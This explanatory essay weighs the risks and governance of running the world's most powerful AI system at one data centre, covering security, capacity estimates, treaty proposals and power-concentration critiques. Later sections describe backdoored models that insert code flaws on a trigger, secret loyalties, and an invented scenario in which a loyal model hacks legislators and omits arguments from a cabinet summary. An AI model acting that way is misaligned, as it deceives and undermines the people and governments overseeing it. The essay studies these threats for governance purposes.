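# Running a very powerful AI system in only one location: risks and governance

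## What it means for an AI system to be in only one location

Single-site deployment means running an AI system only on hardware in one physical location, regardless of who uses it or from where. It becomes a question for governments when the system is far more capable than its rivals. Suppose one data centre holds the only running copies of the strongest AI system in the world. One company runs it, and the site is subject to one government's laws. Some writers on AI governance think a guarded facility like this is the safest place for such a system. Others think the main danger would be whoever holds it. A third group would keep the hardware in one place but divide authority over it among several parties.

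The best-known account of such a system comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies could run in dozens of buildings on several continents and still meet his definition, although the phrase implies a single site.

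### Weights, training and instances

A current AI model is a very large set of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that weights are just a list of numbers, so keeping them secret is the same as keeping them safe from theft. The developer produces the weights through training, which takes weeks or months. It repeatedly gives the model text and tasks, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly. Running the model does not change the weights. Chips load them into memory and use them to calculate an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

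Training a model and running it need not happen in the same place. A developer can train a model in Texas, copy its weights and run it in Ohio. A copy on a disk does nothing by itself, but anyone who has it and enough chips can run the system. The technology does not confine a system to one site, so the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system and can change, restrict or stop it, has to do so by making sure that nobody ever loads a second copy of the weights onto chips elsewhere.

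An instance is one running copy of a model, but instances do not match machines one to one. The chip designer NVIDIA links 72 chips into a single rack so that together they can hold a large model. At the rates NVIDIA reports for its GB300 chips, such a rack can serve about 4,100 AI agents at once. Each agent has its own task and its own record of what it has done so far, so it is effectively a separate copy to anyone dealing with it.

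### Four things that can be single

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed sorting futures by whether AI's rapid rise happens inside one organisation in one country or across many. A forum post written in reply, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, objects that "concentrated" conflates three questions: who develops the leading models, who hosts them and sells the service, and who decides what the running copies do. For example, a few firms might develop all the leading models and license them to hundreds of hosts, or a few hosts might serve billions of customers who each set their own tasks.

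"One location" can mean one physical site, one operator, one jurisdiction (the state whose laws and orders bind the site and its operator) or, if all the copies act as one, one AI agent. A system can be in one location in any of these senses without being so in the others.

A single site can serve several organisations and fall under more than one state's laws. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is by current estimates the largest AI data centre in the world. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns the chips, but SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor all use them, according to *Colossus 2*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings. At the older site nearby, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI as the chips' owner and Anthropic as their only user. To get power quickly for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI put gas turbines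 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval there was faster. Both states are under the same national government, and it would be very odd to build a site that fell under two.

A single operator can run an AI system across several sites, suppliers and countries. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents computing power from several firms in the United States, and on December 1, 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded that its 200-megawatt site in the United Arab Emirates had begun operating. Brundage's proposal for a "CERN for AI" goes further. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, which Brundage says may be physically decentralised. The project would then have one management but several sites and governments.

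A single jurisdiction can contain many sites and operators, as the United States does. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, and the United States has more of them than any other country, including 15 in Texas and 7 each in Ohio and Virginia. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI own the five largest. These companies compete with one another, but one legislature could bind them all. In the discussion below the forum post, its writer concedes that real control may always have been in the government's hands, since a government could pass a law to nationalise AI.

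The last sense is the hardest to define. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's models and a cluster of cheap open-source ones, and somewhere in the chain an AI authorises what turns out to be a federal crime. Arbel and colleagues find no physical object that settles whether the eighteen matching copies are one agent or eighteen, because even one conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. They look instead for a stable set of goals. By that test, copies spread over many sites and operators could be one agent if they pursued one aim, and a single building could hold millions of agents with nothing in common but their weights. Amodei's definition allows both, since the copies can work on unrelated tasks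 or all together.

People who fear a hostile AI takeover often assume that the AI would be a single agent. The forum post argues that having few developers or few hosts does not mean there is only one agent. Copies of an AI are less likely to unite behind one goal if billions of users direct them to different ends and retrain some of them for their own purposes.

A commenter on the post doubted that the questions can be separated. The commenter argued that whoever holds the hardware and software can cut everyone else off, and would probably do so once AI became powerful enough to be worth hoarding. The post's writer gave rented servers as a counterexample. Amazon has final control over the machines in its data centres, but customers decide what runs on them, because Amazon depends on their fees and could not use all that capacity itself. Contracts and law might protect an AI customer as they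 protect a bank customer.

An ordinary cloud business has a reason to leave customers in control of what they rent, because it wants their future fees. A company with the only copy of a system that can do the work of millions of experts may have better uses for it than renting it out, in which case future fees would restrain it very little. Customers at such a site would have day-to-day control only for as long as the operator, or the state behind it, found that convenient.

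### From internal use to a public service

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This is the most closed of four arrangements. The second is restricted access, where approved outsiders can also use the system. The third is a public service run from one site, and the fourth is a public service run from many sites, some of which may belong to other companies. The single data centre in the opening example could fit any of the first three, so a system in only one location can still be open to the public.

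Stix and colleagues expect more systems to stay at the closed end. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest labour, and a company that uses its best model to automate their work can pull further ahead of competitors without access to it. They think some systems may remain internal for as long as they are in use.

No leading system is publicly known to run at only one site today, and the evidence on released models suggests that they run at several. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, about 50% more than the largest single site has now, and notes that Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI lists a third very large site, at New Carlisle, under both Anthropic and Amazon. These facts do not prove where a particular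 model runs on a particular day, but they would be hard to reconcile with a popular service running in only one building.

An unreleased model that only its developer's staff can use might well be in only one building, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's statement that the public knows very little about internal deployments.

A single site can now hold enough hardware to run a very powerful AI system. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022. By that measure, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, more than the roughly 1.1 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had across all its suppliers in 2025.

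The boundary between sites is partly a convention. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are less than roughly 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them.

### How many instances one site can run

Four quantities give an estimate:

instances = power for computing × share used for running models ÷ power per chip × instances per chip

In August 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2's power for computing at 946 megawatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave that figure in early November. On November 27, the group raised it to 1,246 megawatts, which can serve as an upper value.

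Only part of this goes to running models, and the rest goes to training and experiments. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts the share for running models at about 44% for OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on running models that year and $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, according to Epoch AI's spending breakdown, so running models took about 40% of the total.

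A SpaceX securities filing that Epoch AI cites describes two clusters of 110,000 chips each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Dividing 946 megawatts by 440,000 chips gives 2.15 kilowatts per chip, which includes each chip's share of the power used by the surrounding servers and network.

The last quantity comes from a hardware test described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The test replays real sessions in which AI agents fix software, adding agents until the service becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, each running at about 30 tokens a second, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The same model ran only 1.4 agents per chip on the older H200.

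A 44% share of 946 megawatts is 416 megawatts, enough to power about 194,000 chips. At 57.5 agents per chip, these chips could run about 11 million instances.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 946 MW | 946 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Share used for running models | 40% | 44% | 100% |
| Power per chip | 2.15 kW | 2.15 kW | 2.15 kW |
| Instances per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
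| Instances | about 250,000 | about 11 million | about 33 million |

The low case uses the H200's figure to represent a model that is as demanding for new chips as DeepSeek's is for old ones. In the high case, the operator has stopped training and uses every chip to run the system.

Nearly all the uncertainty is in the number of instances per chip. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, a small error compared with the fortyfold gap between chips. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their best models are, and the strongest system in the world would probably be larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA also tuned the GB300 set-up itself, and a quarter of the 440,000 chips are an older type. These factors put the true figure below 11 million. Running each agent faster would also lower the figure, because the site would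 have to run fewer agents.

NVIDIA also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, but the test counts only the power that the chips themselves draw and leaves out processors, networking and cooling. The figure therefore does not apply to a whole site's supply. Multiplying it by the same 416 megawatts would give over 25 million instances, which would overstate how many the site could run.

Epoch AI's study of OpenAI provides a rough check using a different method. It divides the number of tokens that OpenAI's hardware could produce in a day by the number needed to match a day of human work. This gives about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The study assumes that about 480,000 H100 equivalents are used to run models, which is almost exactly what 44% of Colossus 2 came to before the November revision. A digital worker is not the same unit as an instance,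 and the range is very wide, but both methods give estimates in the millions, as does Amodei's definition.

Any such number will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing power.

### How far away the users can be

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, and no user can be more than about 20,000 kilometres from a site, measured along the Earth's surface. For the farthest user, a request and its reply therefore take about 0.1 seconds each, or 0.2 seconds in total. Real cables take detours, which add some delay.

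The delay from distance hardly matters for most work. The service levels in Artificial Analysis' test allow 3 to 10 seconds before the first token appears, so the longest possible trip uses up 2% to 7% of a delay that customers already accept. An agent that keeps reaching back to the user's own computer repeats the trip many times, which would add about 40 seconds over a session of 200 steps, the longest in the test. A person waiting for a finished piece of software would not notice that, but a robot that had to catch a falling glass would need a smaller model close by.

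Volume is not a major obstacle either. Eleven million instances each writing 30 tokens a second without a break would produce about 29 trillion tokens a day, though the real output would be lower because agents pause while their tools run. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day for all its users in 2025.

One site can therefore serve users anywhere in the world, so distance is not a good reason to exclude people in Jakarta or Lagos. Scarcity is a better reason, since 11 million instances come to roughly one for every 700 people alive, but someone still has to choose who goes without. The operator, or the government with authority over it, decides who gets access to a single-site system and for what.

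## The case for keeping the system in one guarded facility

The case for a single guarded facility begins with theft. Anyone who steals a system's weights can copy them again, so one leak ends the operator's control over who runs the system. Suppose that each site with a copy has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With n sites, the chance of at least one leak is

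1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each site had an independent 5% chance of being breached, ten sites would have about a 40% chance of at least one breach. Real sites share software and suppliers, so their risks are not independent, and spies would concentrate on a site that held the only copy. But the operator of a single site could also spend its whole security budget on one set of walls, guards and screened hardware instead of dividing it among ten.

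A single site also needs fewer people with access to the weights, and a few hundred people are easier to vet thoroughly than many thousands. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the national security consultancy Gladstone AI, relays a former OpenAI researcher's account of a flaw that would have let any employee copy the company's weights out unnoticed. The researcher said OpenAI left the flaw unfixed for months.

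Guarding a building does less to protect the ideas behind the system. Harris and Harris interviewed researchers who believed that a single insight could make a rival's training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain that insight to another in ten minutes.

A single site would also make inspection easier. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, notes that large computing sites, being physical, are easier to monitor and restrict than data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. If the law allows advanced AI at only one location, any large AI cluster elsewhere is a violation, and inspectors don't need to work out what its owner is using it for.

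An operator with no rival close behind can also stop to fix a problem with less risk of being overtaken. If a company in a race finds that its new model deceives testers, it has to weigh every week spent on the problem against the chance that a competitor gets ahead. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, argues that a monopoly on developing such AI could reduce racing and leave more time to manage its risks.

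That extra time comes from the lack of rivals, so a company without competitors would have just as much of it with ten sites. A company in a race would have none, even if it kept its system in one well-guarded building. Any plan for a single facility therefore also needs a plan for holding everyone else back.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a treaty that would create an organisation, MAGIC, to run "the world's only advanced AI facility". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most human work.) The organisation's members would ban anyone else from building such systems. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because it may become dangerous during training. Someone has to watch the training and be able to stop it, which is easier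 in one place.

Members would enforce the ban by limiting the computing power used in training. They would require cloud companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Runs above a lower threshold would need audits and regular reports. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs, so the first stage would need no new domestic monitoring. Later, members would keep a directory of AI chips and restrict exports of chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that didn't join or that broke the rules.

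Researchers at the facility would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. They would look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. Once they had a provably safe model that matched existing ones, they would slowly make it more capable. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

The facility's most sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a country like Singapore as a possible host because of its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

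The Manhattan Project is a poor example for supporters of a single facility, who also cite it as proof that a large project can keep a secret. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its remote and guarded laboratory in Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

Any country could join MAGIC and share in what it produced. The first products would be scientific results from specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Every member could have these results, because sharing them with one more country costs almost nothing. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members could deploy them and divide the income. A country with no AI industry would be much better off with this arrangement than with a race between a few foreign companies.

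Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising research would probably slow it down, since several groups with different approaches would make faster progress on safety. They have little evidence so far that the safer designs will work, and they expect such designs to be less capable for the same computing power. Even the safety research could do harm if it leaked. For example, a technique that gets the same ability from a smaller model might make the largest existing models much stronger. Wide membership also conflicts with secrecy, so they would let many countries join the ban but admit few people to the most advanced work.

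Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This is closer to Brundage's pooled project with several sites. If nine laboratories each held the weights, the chance of a leak in the example above would be 37% a year, almost as high as with ten separate companies. But the network would still have no rivals, so it would still have time to pause.

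The proposal leaves open how governments would come to agree on any of this.

### How far training has passed the threshold

The largest known training run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 500 times MAGIC's limit. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate up to Grok 4's release in July 2025 implies that the largest runs used around 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the limit. That was already about 30 times the limit. If the trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest runs now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 times the limit.

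Training runs above the limit have become routine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. GPT-4 was supposed to be the starting point for MAGIC's research. Meta's Llama-3 70B, which anyone can download, took just under 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, which is nearly ten times the limit.

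A ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would now stop a great deal of ordinary work but leave existing models in use. MAGIC would have to take over the companies' best models to begin at the frontier, and thousands of people would still have copies of weaker ones. It could become the only place where general-purpose AI kept advancing through large training runs, but there would still be powerful AI in many other places.

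Raising the limit to 10²⁷ FLOP would spare most existing work, but developers could then use better algorithms to build stronger models without crossing it. To prevent this, Hausenloy and colleagues said that MAGIC should lower its threshold as algorithms improve. Governments would find that much harder now than in 2023, because many more developers would have to stop.

A low limit is also hard to enforce. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, a set of notes on a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, calculates that 16 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years under favourable assumptions. At the same rate, about 400 H100s would take a month, and the 1.5 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 would take about 11 minutes if one run could use them all. The notes estimate that 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so 400 would cost about $12 million.

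Many companies could afford a cluster of 400 H100 equivalents, and inspectors might not find it. According to the notes, intelligence services can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100 equivalents. It is uncertain whether they can locate those with 1,000, and they are expected to have real difficulty with those below 100. At 400, a ban would depend on sales records and informants.

### A purpose-built American site

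Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, data centre builders and AI researchers, about how the United States could run a government-backed superintelligence project. They propose a new data centre far from any city, with security built in from the start.

One argument for a single guarded facility is that existing data centres would be very hard to convert. Computers give off electromagnetic signals that a nearby spy can use to reconstruct what they are doing. Defending against this means keeping servers away from the walls, which changes the layout of the whole campus. Several teams studying whether an existing data centre could reach the necessary standard had preliminarily concluded that it could not. Security Level 5, the top level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, covers attacks by the most capable states.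 One security expert thought that reaching it would almost certainly require new facilities.

Harris and Harris would rather not spread one computing cluster across campuses in different states. Intelligence specialists told them that even private fibre links between campuses would be too easy to attack. This is a reason not to split a cluster, but it would not rule out two complete facilities. Harris and Harris sometimes refer to "sites" in the plural.

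A remote site would be harder for spies to watch or infiltrate, and an attack on it would do less harm to neighbours. Only vetted staff would work there. Harris and Harris expect some AI researchers to refuse to leave San Francisco for a life under surveillance, but think many of the best would accept it to be part of the project.

Even so, they do not believe any facility can be made completely secure, partly because they found cheap ways to disable an expensive data centre. They want the project to include offensive operations against rival countries' AI programmes from the start. They also want its leaders to be able to halt development if there is a serious breach, if evidence suggests people could not control a superintelligence, or if oversight of the project is close to failing.

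In this version, the time available for a halt depends on the American lead. If a Chinese project is six months behind, the United States can halt for six months before the Chinese project catches up. Harris and Harris say that theft would immediately wipe out the part of the lead that comes from training a better base model. They therefore want to secure the laboratories before speeding up research, since otherwise each advance might help China as much as the United States.

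### Gathering chips under an international body

More recent international plans have moved away from a single laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Its members would move their AI chips into a smaller number of declared data centres, where inspectors could check how people were using them. MIRI suggests capping any unmonitored facility at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips.

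Under the plan in the treaty notes from If Anyone Builds It, owners of large data centres could keep them if their own government and an international agency monitored them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Finding the largest sites could take days or weeks, but moving the chips could take longer because some receiving sites would first have to expand.

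According to the notes, gathering chips in a few places compensates for a weakness in current hardware. Today's chips lack reliable built-in ways to report how people are using them, so inspectors need to know where the chips are. By the notes' estimate, chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, plus time to produce new ones or modify old ones. Governments might then be able to monitor AI chips anywhere, which would largely remove the inspectors' reason for preferring a few sites.

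Some supporters of international control would go further and have the international body control the facilities. The body would move most of the world's computing for training and running AI into a few remote sites, starting with the largest existing facilities. Member countries would use its AI systems on that hardware for purposes it had approved. Unlike MAGIC's limit on training, this plan would also cover running models, so no country could secretly use its chips to run millions of copies of an existing model. The drawback is that the body would have far more power than an inspectorate.

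### Where the international and national versions part

The main disagreement is about cooperation with China. MAGIC relies on the United States and China to lead the ban together. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took such cooperation seriously, and they cite Russia's breaches of a nuclear missile treaty and China's refusal to discuss its growing arsenal. They would consider an agreement only if it could be enforced without trust, using technology they think is years away.

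Their own findings weaken this argument somewhat. Everyone they asked agreed that the United States could not hide the energy use of a superintelligence project from its adversaries, and China would presumably have the same trouble hiding one from the United States. Each country could then check whether the other was building a giant new site, even without trusting the other. Neither could be as sure about smaller clusters or activity inside an existing data centre, and detecting a violation would not necessarily enable either country to stop it.

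The two versions also need different places. Harris and Harris most want a site far from people, and Singapore, though it may be politically neutral, is too densely populated to have one. It would also have to import a huge amount of hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. An American site could use nearby chips and staff, but other governments would have little reason to accept it as the only one.

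Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives it considers feasible, but warns that more participants could mean more bureaucracy and weaker information security. An American project would not avoid the security problem entirely. Harris and Harris want such a project to vet and hire foreign experts too, and a senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading American AI companies were born abroad.

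### Sending out results or running a service

A facility with no network connection can still export results. MAGIC's staff could take a drug design or a mathematical proof out of the facility, check it and give it to every member. They could check only a small share of the system's output. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. A thousand reviewers could read 160 million tokens a day, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 29 trillion that a site like Colossus 2 might produce. This may be acceptable for research, because a million pages of failed attempts can lead to a ten-page proof, and reviewers would need to check only the proof.

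Customers of a live service expect answers in seconds, so their questions have to enter the site and the answers have to leave it over a network, with software checking most of them. An AI agent that fixes a company's code or manages its accounts needs even more access. By connecting the system to customers, the operator gives up the isolation that was meant to protect it. The operator could send customers copies of the model instead, but then the system would no longer run at only one site.

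Both plans have this problem. Hausenloy and colleagues expect member countries eventually to deploy MAGIC's general-purpose systems, and they mention a version in which outsiders would use its computing power remotely. Harris and Harris want a way for the project's capabilities to reach the free market, and suggest repaying investors by selling models once that is safe. They also want to use new capabilities quickly against adversaries, and note that the project might loosen the controls on its AI to support cyberattacks.

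The cost would add to the pressure. Harris and Harris expected their project to cost well over $300 billion a year, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that the largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Scientific results might eventually be worth that much, but investors used to monthly subscription revenue would have to wait for them.

The operator could keep its newest system isolated and license older, better-tested ones to ordinary data centres. That would preserve most of the security and bring in some income, but everyone outside would work with a weaker system than the staff inside.

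## The case that a sole holder is the greater danger

Critics of a single facility worry about the gap between the staff inside and everyone outside. Walls, guards and vetting protect the system from outsiders but do not restrain the people who already control it. A remote, secretive site would make it easier for them to misuse it unseen.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, discusses a centralised project, which a government could create by merging the leading Western AI companies, most of them American, or by shutting down all but one. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that such a project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

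The argument is more about who operates the system than where it runs, so it matters for single-site deployment only when the system has no rival. In that case, using one site would add somewhat to the danger, because a single site would need fewer staff and so fewer people could notice a crime.

### What a project gains when it has no competitors

Rival companies are good at exposing each other's wrongdoing. They employ engineers who know how advanced models work, and they can win customers by showing that a competitor's model is unsafe or dishonest. If only one project remains, most of the people able to spot wrongdoing work for it. Forethought adds that competing developers have to persuade customers that their AI serves the customer rather than its maker. A sole supplier could tilt its system's advice in its own favour without losing customers to a rival.

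Competition also forces companies to sell their best models. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself loses revenue to a rival that sells one nearly as good. Without the rival, it could keep the newest version for its own staff and sell an older one. It would still want income, especially with a data centre to pay for, but a monopolist can often earn more by charging a few customers a great deal than by selling to everyone at a low price.

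People outside the project would therefore have less capable AI than they would in a competitive market. A newspaper checking the operator's claims, or a small country negotiating with it, would be using a weaker system than the operator. Forethought expects future AI to let people improve their lives on an unprecedented scale, so being a generation behind could mean a serious loss of power.

The last mechanism is closer ties to one government. A president has only so much time, and can work far more closely with one AI project than with six. The project would gain access to things it could not build itself, such as intelligence agencies and armed forces. The government would become less independent of the project, and so less able to police it.

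Some of this closeness between government and AI developers already exists. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, note that the only American bodies able to test advanced models for hidden objectives are part of the executive branch. That branch also awards government contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI developers, each worth up to $200 million. A company might bias its model towards the president's interests without being asked, to improve its chances of a contract. Dillingham and colleagues have no example of a company doing this with an AI model. They base their concern on the incentive and on firms in other regulated industries, which have learned to anticipate what regulators want.

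### How confident Forethought is

Hadshar and Davidson call their work a rough research note and say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. They doubt that a single project would do much to reduce racing or theft, partly because they expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights. They also assume that the American government could regulate and secure several companies at once. If it could not, a single project would look better.

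Forethought prefers several projects because competition spreads power without relying on anyone to keep a promise. A single project could ignore even an excellent charter once it became powerful enough, and Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably prevent this.

Even so, Hadshar and Davidson think the number of projects matters less than how well people run them. An accountable single project could be better than several companies under regulation that wastes their time and misses the real dangers. They prefer measures that help in either case, such as ways to stop anyone building hidden loyalties into AI. Forethought's paper on an international project is more favourable to a monopoly, though one held by a coalition of governments.

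### From controlling the system to controlling a state

A company can dominate an industry without being able to overthrow a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state. The report starts from the fact that rulers need help. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to cancel it and soldiers to deal with the crowds, and the plan will fail if enough of them refuse.

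AI could remove a leader's need for other people's help. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, note that heads of state have always depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Company heads similarly depend on boards and executives. If AI systems did these people's work and obeyed the person at the top, no one could restrain that person by refusing to cooperate.

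Ordinary citizens would lose influence too. Governments need workers to pay taxes and recruits to serve in the army, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people reasonably healthy and content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, and a general strike would do it little harm. A country could drift into this position through a series of sensible budget decisions, without anyone planning it, and most of the obstacles to a later seizure of power would then be gone.

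In the simplest case that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, a government openly trains its military AI to obey the head of state, who then gives it an illegal order. Training the AI to obey the law instead would make this kind of abuse harder, although someone would still have to decide how the AI should act when lawyers disagree about the law.

#### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system does its ordinary work well and helps that person or group only when it can do so unnoticed. If it also helps train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on, so a single act of tampering could affect every later version.

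Researchers have already shown that parts of this are possible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can train simple secret loyalties into downloadable models, and that auditors who can only question the model do not detect them. It also cites a deployed frontier model that looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this does not prove that anyone trained the model to favour that person.

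Dillingham and colleagues describe two related experiments. In the first, in 2024, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning. In the second, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed.

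The second result matters for a single guarded site, where security depends on letting very few people near the weights. Stricter limits on access leave fewer people able to carry out the kind of audit that worked. Competition would also help, because if three companies built their models separately, a government could give all three the same task and investigate when one gave an odd answer. A plotter would find it much harder to corrupt all three models than just one. With a sole site, the government could compare the system only with weaker models or other versions from the same operator.

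Nobody has found a secret loyalty that could help someone take over a country. The experiments used current models and fairly narrow goals. It would be harder to build a loyalty that had to work for years in situations its designer never imagined, and it might also become apparent at the wrong moment.

#### Exclusive access

A group with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons. The danger depends mostly on how far ahead the group is. Skilled hackers, for example, are most dangerous when defenders have no comparable AI.

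*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a small lead might become a very large one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. Suppose one of them is three months ahead when its AI becomes able to do AI research, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time the next company reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old rate. Police and armies might then have to rely on the leader's AI to defend against that same AI.

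The narrow gap between companies and their use of some unreleased models are observed facts, but the tenfold acceleration is an assumption. If slow experiments or a chip shortage hold research back, the lead will grow much less.

### A scenario at the only site

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a fair test for arguments of this kind. They must show that power is concentrated and also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The following invented case illustrates the points of failure.

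Suppose the only site runs 11 million instances, the central estimate given earlier for Colossus 2, and three executives at the operator decide that no government should ever be able to take the site from them.

The executives first need a version of the model that will help them commit crimes. The version customers use refuses to, so they ask for a test version that doesn't. An engineer has to grant them access and could say no or report the request. If the developer has trained every version to obey the law, the test version may refuse too, unless the executives can have it retrained.

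Next, the executives assign 11,000 instances, a thousandth of the total, to plan by working out which officials could block them and what each one wants or fears. At 30 tokens a second, these instances could write 28.5 billion tokens a day. Checking all of it would take about 178,000 people at the reading speed used earlier. But the executives' own instructions might fill only a few pages, and an auditor who read those would understand the plot within a few hours. This check works only if the executives cannot delete the instructions or dismiss the auditor.

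The instances then break into the email accounts of regulators and legislators. If the site is isolated, someone has to connect it to the outside world first, and the network staff could notice. If it serves customers, the instances can hide the attack among customer traffic. The targets' security teams might still detect the break-in, but they would be defending against a system better than any they could buy.

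With the stolen emails, the executives can approach each legislator separately, giving one a generous donation and another expert help with a difficult campaign. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes personalised lobbying of this kind. But any legislator who receives an improper offer can publish it, and journalists can ask why a whole committee has suddenly changed its mind. 80,000 Hours admits that nobody knows how well AI persuasion will work, and people may already be fairly good at resisting it.

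Two years later, the government buys the system for its ministries and military planners. The version it receives is secretly loyal to the three executives. Purchasing officials could insist that independent auditors see the weights and training data. They could also keep a weaker system from another supplier for comparison, and enough experienced staff to run the ministries without AI, though repeated budget cuts would eliminate those staff.

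Finally, a minister proposes breaking up the company. The system forecasts an economic disaster and leaves the best arguments for the proposal out of its summaries, so the cabinet drops the plan. If the minister persists, the government can still send the police to the site or cut off its electricity. A single location would help here, because the government would have one building to disconnect instead of twenty. But if the ministries ran on the system, disconnecting it would also shut down the government's tax collection and much of its defence planning.

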